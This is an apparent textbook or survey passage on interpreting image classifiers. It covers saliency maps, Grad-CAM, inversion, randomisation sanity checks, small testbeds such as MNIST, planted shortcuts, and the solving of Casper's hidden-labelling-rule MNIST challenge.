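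Springenberg and colleagues needed a new method because their network had no max pooling and so provided no switches. Without them, the deconvnet produced clear patterns for the first three layers but nothing recognisable for higher ones. They explain that a higher neuron responds to many different images, so there is no single pattern to reconstruct unless the method uses a particular image. When they inserted max pooling into the trained network to obtain switches, guided backpropagation gave pictures that they judged by eye to be sharp, whether or not it used the switches.

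Some of this sharpness would appear whatever the network had learned. In its last step, guided backpropagation adds up first-layer filters $w_j$, each multiplied by a signal $s_j$ that is never negative, and it uses only filters that were active. Without biases, a filter is active on a patch $x$ only if $w_j \cdot x$ is positive, so

$$x \cdot \sum_j s_j w_j = \sum_j s_j\,(w_j \cdot x) \ge 0 .$$

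The sum therefore tends to resemble the patch, even if the weights are random. An ordinary gradient lacks this tendency because its negative signals subtract some of the filters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) summarises a theoretical analysis in which Nie, Zhang and Patel also found that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly recover the input image.

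### Occlusion tests

In the grey-square test described earlier, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the predicted class changed to "tennis ball" because the picture contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to lettering, but the classification depended most on a wheel. In another photograph, the most active channel responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on a dog. In both of these photographs, a feature visualisation of the most active channel would have explained the label poorly.

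Occlusion measures the effect of an actual change to the image, whereas a gradient gives only the slope at one point. Occlusion is slower because each position requires another forward pass. Moving a 7×7 square one pixel at a time across an MNIST digit takes 22 × 22 = 484 passes.

Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the square also affected which features appeared important. The network may respond to the edges of a plain square, so their software can fill the square with random values instead. On images of digits, a grey square adds ink to blank paper. A blank square avoids this but can only remove ink, so placing one over the gap on the left side of a 3 changes almost nothing, even though that gap distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

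This problem also affects tests that compare attribution methods. A deletion test replaces the pixels that a map marks as most important and measures how fast the score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ran such tests on more than 15 methods with a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed depending on what replaced the pixels.

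They proved that this happens even for a linear model. For example, with weights of (1, 3) and pixel values of (0.9, 0.2), setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.9, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.6. The first pixel therefore matters more, and gradient × input ranks the two correctly. If noise of a fixed size is added instead, the score changes in proportion to the weights alone, so the second pixel matters more and the plain gradient gives the correct ranking. Picard and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with pixels from an image that keeps the activations in a late layer close to zero. They compute this image with MACO, the feature visualisation method described earlier.

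### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and compute the class scores directly from those averages. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $w^c_k$ is the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, then

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big) .$$

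The expression in brackets is the map. It divides the score exactly among the positions, apart from the constant $Z$.

Many networks have other layers between the last convolution and the scores. For these, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight with the average gradient of the class score with respect to the channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} , \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big) .$$

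The final ReLU removes positions that count against the class. For example, suppose two channels have 2×2 activations that are all zero except for a 4 in the top-left corner of the first and a 3 in the bottom-right corner of the second. With channel weights of 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 in the top-left corner and −3 in the bottom-right, and ReLU leaves only the 2. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the desired object.

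Averaging the gradient discards information about position, which matters more for centred digits than for photographs. In the example network, the gradient of a logit with respect to the 4×4 pooled channels is the weights of the last layer, so a channel's $\alpha$ is the average of 16 weights. Suppose one channel detects horizontal strokes, and its weights for the digit 7 are +1 in the top two rows and −1 in the bottom two. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight, even if a stroke at the top is the reason the network classified the image as a 7.

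Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a box drawn around the brightest region of a map matched the labelled object. On VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the error was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with gradient saliency maps, counting wrong classifications as errors. CAM had an error of 57.2%, and it required a modified network whose classification error was three percentage points higher. These figures measure how well a map locates the object, which is useful for finding objects but doesn't directly test what the network used. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water rather than the boat.

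Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, with 14×14 positions for VGG-16. Guided backpropagation shows fine detail, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog its maps for the two animals were nearly identical. *Guided Grad-CAM* enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map, which gives a map of the chosen animal with details such as stripes and ears.

### What inversion recovers at each depth

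In the inversion experiment mentioned earlier, Mahendran and Vedaldi used a close copy of AlexNet and 100 ImageNet photographs. The reconstructions were fuzzier from deeper convolutional layers, and those from the later, fully connected layers contained similar parts in a different arrangement. Reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, in various positions and sizes. This suggests that the late layers record which parts are present more reliably than where they are or how many there are.

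The method also showed differences within a layer. Reconstructions from the central 5×5 neurons often covered a much smaller area than those neurons' theoretical receptive field, so pixels near the edge of the field had little influence. The network's early channels form two separate groups. One group preserved mostly broad areas of colour and the other preserved fine differences in brightness, though nobody had designed them to differ this way.

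The reconstruction error compares activations, not pixels, so a picture with a low error can still be a poor copy of the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi divided the distance between the activations of the picture and the original by the average distance between those of two different photographs. The last layer had the lowest error, 8.5%, although its pictures were the least faithful. With a penalty 100 times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images hardly resembled photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi had chosen the penalties partly by how the pictures looked, and used one 100 times as strong for the last layers as for the first. Some of the apparent loss of detail with depth may therefore come from the penalty.

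A second network can learn to do the inversion. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained such networks and recovered an image's colours and rough contours from high layers, and even from the class probabilities. Deep layers thus keep more information than the rearranged flamingos might suggest, but a trained inverter also learns what photographs usually contain. If it receives a high probability for "flamingo", it can produce something pink without any information about that photograph's colours.

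### Randomising the weights and the labels

An attribution map can look convincing because it outlines the object, but an edge detector would do the same without any network. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two tests. In the *weight test*, a researcher computes a map for the trained network, replaces some or all of its weights with random numbers and computes the map again. In the *label test*, the researcher trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so it must memorise the labels, and compares the two networks' maps. If a map stays the same, it cannot explain what the network learned.

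They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a later version of Inception V1 trained on ImageNet, and on two small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One small network was convolutional. It resembles the example network but is larger, with 32 and 64 filters and a further layer of 1,024 units, and it classified 99.2% of MNIST's test digits correctly. The other had no convolutions. In one version of the test they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and in another, one layer at a time. For the label test they trained the small networks until they fitted over 95% of the shuffled labels, while accuracy on test images stayed at chance.

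They compared maps by eye and with several measures, mainly rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the pixels identically and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed the correlation for both the signed and the absolute values.

| Map | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered regions |
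| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the digit remained visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged | Changed somewhat, but most of the digit stayed highlighted |

Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so it also hardly changed in the weight test, although Grad-CAM did change. In another example, Adebayo and colleagues computed guided maps of a skeletal X-ray from a network trained to estimate a child's age and from a copy with random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable.

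A one-layer network helps to explain why outlines still appear in a gradient map when the weights are random. The network applies a random 3×3 filter, then ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. In a uniform area this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the map is flat, but the pattern changes at an edge, and so does the map. For gradient × input on MNIST, the blank background is enough to explain the outlines, because its pixels are zero and so is the product.

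### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the randomisation test if one compares signed maps. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves found that the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but they were concerned that a person looking at the usual unsigned map would not notice the change. Both points are correct, and together they are a reason to display the signs.

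Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a more serious objection, which applies especially to MNIST. The digit is the only thing in the image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too. Similar maps then reveal nothing about the method. To separate the two possibilities, they created tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image:

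- They erased half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. Guided maps from this network looked clearly different from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
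- They placed two small photographs in one image, only one of which determined the label. Guided maps from the trained network highlighted that one, while maps from a random network highlighted both.

Yona and Greenfeld planted a known cue in the data, as some other tests do, so they knew which region the map should highlight. Their results, shown as example pictures, refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. On ordinary digits, however, the guided map still looks much the same for a trained network as for a random one, so a viewer can learn little about training from it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass their modified test, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

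In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to scoring a method by how much its output changes. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would get an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common, yet it would explain nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are also noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

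They also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the remaining lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times another, and each is multiplied by a random weight from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the smaller one's contribution exceeds the larger one's in only about 3% of the cases where the larger one's is positive. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around the randomised layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

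Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the weight test's ranking. They filled the covered regions with a blurred copy of the photograph, and the findings of Picard and colleagues suggest that a different filling might have changed the ranking. Binder and colleagues agree that a map should depend on the network's parameters, but they recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

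### The tests in 2025 and 2026

The weight test is now routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, with variants that randomise layers in different orders or average over noisy copies of the input. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) pairs it with a test that shuffles the image's pixels instead of the weights. The paper also scores methods by how much their maps change, the practice that Binder and colleagues criticised.

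Some researchers still treat a pass as strong evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights did, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. This does not follow, because a map of random noise would also change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several because of its known shortcomings. SplitLRP, a method in that paper, gave nearly identical maps after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1. On Binder and colleagues' account, some similarity is expected because the convolutional layers were intact, but a value of 1 means that the learned weights of those three layers had almost no effect on how the map ranked pixels.

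*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea from attribution maps to interpretability methods in general. It proposes a statistical test of whether a finding about a trained network is stronger than the same analysis would produce on randomised networks, and calls passing such a test "a low bar". Other comparisons, such as with a partly trained network, can show whether a finding depends on a particular stage of training.

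Conversely, an explanation should stay the same when the network's behaviour does. Kindermans and colleagues tested this in 2019 by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to cancel it. The plain gradient is unaffected, but gradient × input changes because the pixel values have changed, even though every output is identical. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies the same principle to gradients with respect to the weights. It rewrites a network's parameters without altering any output and checks whether decisions based on those gradients, such as which weights to remove, stay the same.

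## MNIST and other small testbeds

Yona and Greenfeld could tell whether a saliency map was right because they had built the correct answer into their images. Researchers rarely know the correct answer for a large network. Nobody knows in advance what a particular unit in Inception V1 responds to, for example, so a picture of that unit can be convincing but wrong. Many researchers therefore try their methods first on a *testbed*, which is a network, dataset and task simple enough for them to check the pictures.

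A testbed's network should be small enough for a researcher to inspect all of it. With the example network, a researcher can look at the picture for every channel and logit instead of choosing the most attractive ones. Retraining should also be quick, so that a researcher can change one thing, keep the rest fixed and see how the pictures change. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, points out that a strong MNIST classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute to train. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained the same small network from scratch on 17 versions of a dataset, each with a coloured patch on a different share of the dog photographs. A network that takes weeks to train is often trained only once, which makes it hard to say whether a detail in its pictures comes from the data, the architecture or the random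 starting weights.

An answer known in advance is the hardest thing for a testbed to provide. A researcher can add a mark to every image of one class, generate images by a rule that determines which pixels matter, or relabel existing images, as in a challenge that asked people to recover a hidden labelling rule from an MNIST network. These methods fix the right answer to the task, but the network may reach it in some other way. The researcher therefore also has to confirm that the network uses the planted feature, for instance by removing that feature and measuring the drop in accuracy.

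### Comparing the datasets

MNIST remains the usual starting point, and *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) describes it as a gold standard for evaluating models. MNIST's small images are also convenient. When *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) compared attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, one method could not handle the 224×224 X-rays.

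MNIST is so easy, however, that very different models get similar scores. Greydanus reports an accuracy of 94% for logistic regression, which only takes weighted sums of the pixels, and more than 99% for networks with and without convolutions. A high score therefore gives little indication of how a network recognises digits. MNIST is also a fixed collection, so researchers cannot smoothly vary how the digits were written or how much noise the images contain.

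Greydanus created MNIST-1D to address these problems. A program generates each example as a curve of 40 numbers that loosely resembles a digit, with adjustable noise, shift and slant. Logistic regression reaches 32% accuracy, a network without convolutions 68% and a convolutional network 94%. When Greydanus shuffled the 40 numbers, the convolutional network fell to 56% and the other two stayed the same, so the convolutional network must have relied on patterns among neighbouring numbers. MNIST-1D is less useful for judging pictures, because an input computed to excite a unit in a network trained on it is a curve rather than an image.

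Other synthetic datasets do contain images. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes a program that renders two kinds of abstract animal, each built from eight blocks. One kind has its arms close together and the other has them spread apart. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated images of circular and square frames and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels.

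| Dataset | Images | What a researcher can control | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | Labels and added marks | Whether a picture contains plausible pen strokes or the added mark |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28, grey | Labels and added marks | Whether a finding about digits also holds for clothing |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | Labels and added marks | Whether a finding survives colour and varied backgrounds |
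| Two4Two | Rendered colour scenes | Arm position, block shape, bend, rotation, location and colours | Whether people notice a planted feature, and whether a map falls on the right part of the scene |
| Circles and squares | 65×65, black and white | Number, size and position of the frames | Whether each pixel counts for or against the answer |

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, so the same network and code run on it. CIFAR-10 differs more from MNIST, because each image has 3,072 numbers instead of 784 and most objects have a background that the network could use as a clue.

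The circles-and-squares images have the most detailed ground truth. If the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle covers 180, every square pixel counts in favour of "squares" and every circle pixel counts against it, compared with a blank image. Mamalakis and colleagues correlated this ideal map with the output of several attribution methods. In their examples, gradient × input and integrated gradients reached about 0.5 to 0.6. The best and worst results both came from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides a class score among the neurons of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. A version that uses only positive contributions marked the circles and the squares as evidence for the same answer, and reached only 0.1 to 0.2. A version that uses this rule in the convolutional layers but keeps negative contributions in the later layers reached 0.8 to 0.9.

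The ideal map describes the task rather than the network. A network that relied mostly on corners and outlines might classify nearly every image correctly, and a faithful map of that network would differ from the ideal one. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their network only approximates the rule. They trained it on 450,000 images to make the approximation close, and it classified just over 99% of the 50,000 test images correctly. A correlation of 0.1 with the ideal map is therefore hard to blame on the network's approximation, but the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 may not mean much.

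### The usual architecture

Small networks for these datasets typically have two stages of convolution and pooling, followed by dense layers, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with 32 channels in the first stage, 64 in the second and a dense layer of 128 neurons before the ten outputs. With 5×5 filters and no padding, this design has about 185,000 parameters, 31 times as many as the example network, and about 71% of them are in the layer of 128 dense neurons. A researcher could still look at a picture for each of the 96 channels, 128 dense neurons and 10 logits.

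A dense neuron can respond to a complete digit, unlike a neuron in the second convolutional layer, because its inputs cover the whole image and it has a separate weight for each position. The example network has no hidden dense layer, so a researcher can read off how much each channel contributed to a logit. Adding a hidden dense layer would make that contribution also depend on which dense neurons are active.

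Researchers often change the network along with the dataset, which complicates any comparison between small and large images. Gevaert and colleagues switched to a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one for ImageNet, and Mamalakis and colleagues used three stages of convolution and pooling for the circles and squares.

### A student trained only on computed images

If a feature visualisation contains what a network has learned, another classifier should be able to learn from it. Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations*, tested this idea because they wanted to build detectors for sleep apnoea without sharing patients' recordings. Their first experiment used MNIST:

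1. They trained a "teacher" on the real digits. It had two stages of convolution and pooling followed by two dense layers, and classified 99.3% of the test digits correctly.
2. They took a generator network with random weights and adjusted those weights until the teacher's output for a chosen digit exceeded 0.99. They then started again with new random weights. Before each search they also pushed the image towards or away from a random selection of digits, so that the searches would end in different places.
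3. They labelled each computed image with the teacher's own answer.
4. They trained a "student" on 60,000 of these images and tested it on real digits.

Unlike the generator Nguyen and colleagues used, which was trained on photographs, this one was never trained on any images, so it could not add information about digits. The table shows the accuracy of seven students on real test digits.

| Student | Trained on real digits | Trained on computed images |
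|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the teacher | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Half as many channels and dense neurons | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Larger, with different pooling and activation functions | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| Smallest convolutional network | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron (dense layers only) | 94.8% | 48.9% |
| Support vector machine | 94.0% | 39.7% |
| Random forest | 92.1% | 23.2% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The convolutional students did far better without training on any real digits, so the images must carry much of what the teacher had learned. The larger network with different pooling scored only one percentage point lower than the one identical to the teacher, so the student did not need to copy the teacher's design exactly.

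The other students, given the same images and labels, learned to classify the computed images but did not generalise to real digits. A support vector machine separates classes using the examples nearest the boundary between them. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that it did badly because the computed images near that boundary differ from the real ones. A convolutional student must apply the same small filters everywhere, which probably steers it towards the local patterns that the teacher uses. The images therefore carry the teacher's knowledge in a form that another convolutional network can use, but they do not describe in general what each digit looks like.

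The computed images are also inefficient training data. A student with the teacher's architecture reached 92.7% with 12,000 computed images and 92.5% with only 400 real digits, so at this level it took about 30 computed images to match one real digit. With 80,000 computed images the student reached 95.7%, barely more than with 60,000.

The best result, 98.1%, came from 120,000 images and two changes to the method. One was to vary the 0.99 threshold at random between 0.90 and 0.99, which had little effect by itself. The other was to replace the single-digit label with all ten of the teacher's output probabilities, which raised accuracy from 95.7% to 97.9% with 60,000 images. Results with these labels are weaker evidence about the images, because the probabilities pass on some of the teacher's knowledge directly. The student can learn from a label of mostly 3 but slightly 8 that the two digits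 are similar, even if this isn't visible in the image.

In another variation, Nikolaidis and colleagues pushed the computed images away from real digits, as measured by activations in the teacher's last hidden layer. The student still reached 94.3%. An image can therefore be useful for training even if it does not produce the hidden activations a real digit would.

An image can contain a great deal of usable information about a network and still mean almost nothing to a person. Nikolaidis and colleagues showed this with 100 images computed from a CIFAR-10 network, which assigned each image to its target class with at least 99% confidence. A second network with the same architecture gave the same answer for 89% of them, and two larger networks did so for 75% and 69%. Five people agreed with the network on only 16% to 40%, although they classified 84% to 93% of real photographs correctly. The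 researchers deliberately used no image prior, so this result does not apply to images from methods such as MACO.

### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the object, such as a watermark. A researcher who plants one knows what it looks like and where it is. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) plants a shortcut in CIFAR-10 images of cats and automobiles, using 300 training images of each. Birchfield trained one network on the original images and another after adding a white 5×5 square to the top-left corner of every automobile image, leaving the cat images unchanged. The table gives each network's accuracy and how often the brightest point of an attribution map fell inside that corner.

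| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Saliency map peaks in the corner | Grad-CAM peaks in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Unmarked | 86.5% | – | – |
| Trained without the square | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | Unmarked | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Trained with the square | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

The fall from 98% to 63% confirms that the second network depended on the square. If the test images had come from the same source as the training images, with the same squares, that network would have appeared better. Both kinds of map revealed the problem. The corner is only 2.4% of the image, so peaks would rarely land there by chance, and none did for the network trained without the square.

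Birchfield considers Grad-CAM more trustworthy because its map usually peaked in the corner even in unmarked images, where the corner contains only background. The peak may be correct, because for this network the absence of a square is evidence for a cat. It may also be an artefact of how Grad-CAM combines channels. Changing the corner of each image and measuring the effect on the score would help to distinguish these explanations.

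These are attribution maps, but the same network would be a good test for activation maximisation. An image computed to maximise "automobile" should contain white squares if the method works. The squares might not be in the corner, because the network pools each channel over all positions before classifying the image, so it keeps little information about where a feature was. A researcher who expected one square in the top-left corner could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

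Bacha and George tested how reliance on a shortcut grows by training networks on dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10 and varying the share of training dogs with the patch from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the networks soon began to label test images of patched ships as dogs, but they still recognised most unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had a patch. A network can thus learn a shortcut and still recognise the object itself, so ordinary test images may not reveal the shortcut.

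Their own method traces an error back to regions of the training images. For patched ships, the highlighted pixels fell increasingly on the patch as the share of patched dogs rose. They measured only five ships at each share, so the trend is more informative than any single value. A similar series for feature visualisation would show how strong a shortcut must be before it appears in the picture.

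A white square is much easier to spot than most real shortcuts. Schuessler and colleagues wanted biases that people could easily miss, so they made the colour and rotation of their animals predict the class along with the arms. The arm positions of the two kinds overlapped slightly, so colour and rotation helped the network tell them apart. They then showed 30 people a grid of 150 images sorted by the network's score, with no other explanation. Most participants (83%) recognised that the network used the arms, but only 43% noticed the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. These figures are a baseline for visualisation methods, which are worth using on this task only if they help more people find the biases than the sorted grid did.

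### Whether the findings carry over to large networks

Greydanus compares MNIST to the fruit fly, from which geneticists learned a great deal about humans because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. Dropout, the Adam optimiser and variational autoencoders all began as MNIST experiments before researchers scaled them up. These examples are encouraging but selective, since ideas that worked on MNIST and then failed on photographs are less likely to be famous.

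We have better reason to expect a finding from a small network to hold in a large one when it follows from how the method works. Gradient × input ignores blank pixels in a network of any size, and a search without an image prior can produce static for a LeNet as well as for an ImageNet network. In such cases, the cause is easier to find in the small network, and a researcher can then check whether it is also present in the large one.

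Rankings of methods on small datasets carry over poorly to larger images. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, mostly with tests that hide or reveal pixels and measure the change in the network's score. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most methods beat a random map on nearly every test, so the tests did little to distinguish useful methods from mediocre ones. On larger images, the methods had distinct strengths, and Grad-CAM, for instance, did well on some tests and badly on others.

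In one case, two methods ranked in opposite orders on MNIST and ImageNet. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference image, and DeepSHAP averages the results over several reference images, which takes longer. DeepSHAP did better for 60% to 80% of ImageNet images on most tests, but DeepLIFT did better for most MNIST images on almost every test. One possible reason is that blank paper is a natural reference for a digit, whereas photographs have no obvious equivalent. A researcher who chose between the methods using MNIST would have dropped the one that works better on photographs.

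Greydanus found that an activation function optimised for MNIST-1D clearly beat standard ones such as ReLU on that dataset, but was only average on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The results of activation maximisation can also differ between datasets, as Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 when they moved from MNIST to larger patches of photographs.

The cause of these differences is less clear. Gevaert and colleagues changed the network as well as the images, so either could explain the reversal. Mamalakis and colleagues found that gradient-based maps were somewhat noisy for the circles and squares and too noisy to interpret for a climate network with nearly twice as many layers. They attribute this to depth, but the climate network was also trained on only 2,370 images and reached only 62% accuracy, so poor training may have contributed. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are useful intermediate steps if the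 researcher changes the images and the network separately.

Feature visualisation does not always produce readable pictures, even for a small network. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zheng, Helian and colleagues, 2026) studied a network with four convolutional layers that counts bacterial colonies in 128×128 colour photographs. Zheng and colleagues computed images for its channels with the procedure from *Feature Visualization*. The early layers produced simple textures, and one channel in the last layer produced red blobs that vaguely resembled colonies. They concluded that the images gave little insight into how the network counts. They looked at only six channels in each layer, 24 out of 370, so they may have missed more informative ones. The task may also suit the method poorly, because a cluster of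 four colonies looks much like a cluster of five. The network often confuses the two, so there may be no distinctive pattern to visualise.

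## Recovering a hidden labelling rule from an MNIST network

A secret labelling rule is harder to find than a white square in a corner, because the person studying the network does not know what kind of thing to expect. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, released a small MNIST network trained on secret labels and challenged others to work out the rule. Feature visualisation helped solve the challenge. Casper has since published the rule, so readers can check the visualisations against it.

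### The challenge

Casper thought that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks, had mostly chosen problems that were too easy. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains of "streetlight" projects, in which researchers pick networks and tasks that suit their methods. Researchers cannot do this when someone else sets the puzzle.

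The network has two stages of convolution, ReLU and pooling, which reduce an image to 400 numbers. A dense layer of 200 neurons follows, and then two logits, one for each label. The design is close to the example network with a hidden dense layer added. The secret rule gave about half of the MNIST images the label 1 and the rest the label 0. Entrants had the network and the images but not the labels, and Casper supplied four hints:

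- There are only two labels.
- The network gives the correct label to 95.58% of the test images.
- One sentence is enough to describe the rule.
- A particular MNIST image, a handwritten 1, may be helpful.

Entrants could use any tool, but to win they had to explain how the network worked and give evidence for the explanation, not just guess the rule.

### A V in the activations

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn began work at a hackathon and had a confirmed solution by May. Heimersheim wrote it up in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* under the username StefanHex (2023).

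They started with the network's output, where the label depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is a weighted sum of the 200 dense neurons plus a constant. To see how those neurons behave together, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. Two directions accounted for roughly 90% of the variance. Plotted along these two directions, the images formed a V with straight arms. Images that the network labelled 0 lay near the corner, and those it labelled 1 lay further out on either arm.

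Two groups of ReLU neurons would produce this shape if they responded to opposite ends of a single scale. Suppose every image has a score $s$, one group responds with ReLU($s$ − 2) and the other responds with ReLU(−2 − $s$). An image with a score of 5 gives the pair (3, 0), one with a score of −5 gives (0, 3), and any score from −2 to 2 gives (0, 0). When plotted, these pairs form two arms that meet at a corner. The network can add the two responses and assign the label 1 if the total is large enough. The plot does not show what the score measures.

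### Pictures of directions and pictures of neurons

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used activation maximisation. They first computed images for several directions in the dense layer: the difference between the logits, the two principal components and the two arms of the V. None of these images gave a clear result.

They then computed an image for each of the 200 neurons and found two main types. One resembled a handwritten 1 with stripes across it. The other resembled the negative of a 1, or "anti-1", with the stroke left blank and ink around it. The neurons that produced these images also had the largest weights in the principal components. Those with "1" images pointed along the right arm, and those with "anti-1" images pointed along the left.

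The weights of the last layer may explain why the picture for the logit difference was unclear. Every neuron that mattered, of either type, raised the score for label 1. An image that maximises their sum would have to excite both types at once, although the two types respond most strongly to opposite images. This does not explain why the pictures for the two arms were also unclear, since each arm relied mainly on one type of neuron.

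The neuron pictures suggested that the network was measuring how much an image resembled a 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore marked the hint image on their plot, and it lay further out on the right arm than any other image. The image furthest out on the left arm was a 0, which did not help them. Eventually they inverted the hint image, replacing each pixel value $t$ with $1 - t$, and the result matched the direction of the left arm.

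### The rule

They found the exact criterion by trial and error. For each candidate, they checked how cleanly it separated the network's two labels and how closely it followed the first principal component. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the version they settled on is

$$s(x) = \sum_i x_i\left(t_i - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \text{label} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } -67.9 < s(x) < -30.4 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

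where $x$ is the image and $t$ is the hint. About 17,000 of the 60,000 training images score above the upper threshold, 14,000 score below the lower one, and 29,000 fall in between.

If the hint were purely black and white, each fully inked pixel would add ½ to the score if it lay on the hint's stroke and subtract ½ otherwise. The table shows the rule applied to four made-up images.

| Image | Inked pixels on the stroke | Inked pixels elsewhere | Score | Label |
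|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| A digit of average thickness | 10 | 90 | −40 | 0 |
| A thick 0 | 5 | 145 | −70 | 1 |
| A thin digit that misses the stroke | 0 | 50 | −25 | 1 |

The third row shows why there is a 0 at the end of the left arm. No handwritten digit looks like the negative of a 1, so the images with the lowest scores are those with a lot of ink away from the stroke. The fourth row shows that "looks like a 1" only roughly describes the other end, because a digit with very little ink also gets the label 1, wherever the ink is.

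Casper's own rule used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a small or large distance from the hint image received the label 1, and images at a medium distance received the label 0. This sounds different from the rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, but for a black-and-white hint the two are the same:

$$\sum_i \lvert x_i - t_i\rvert = \sum_i t_i - 2\,s(x) .$$

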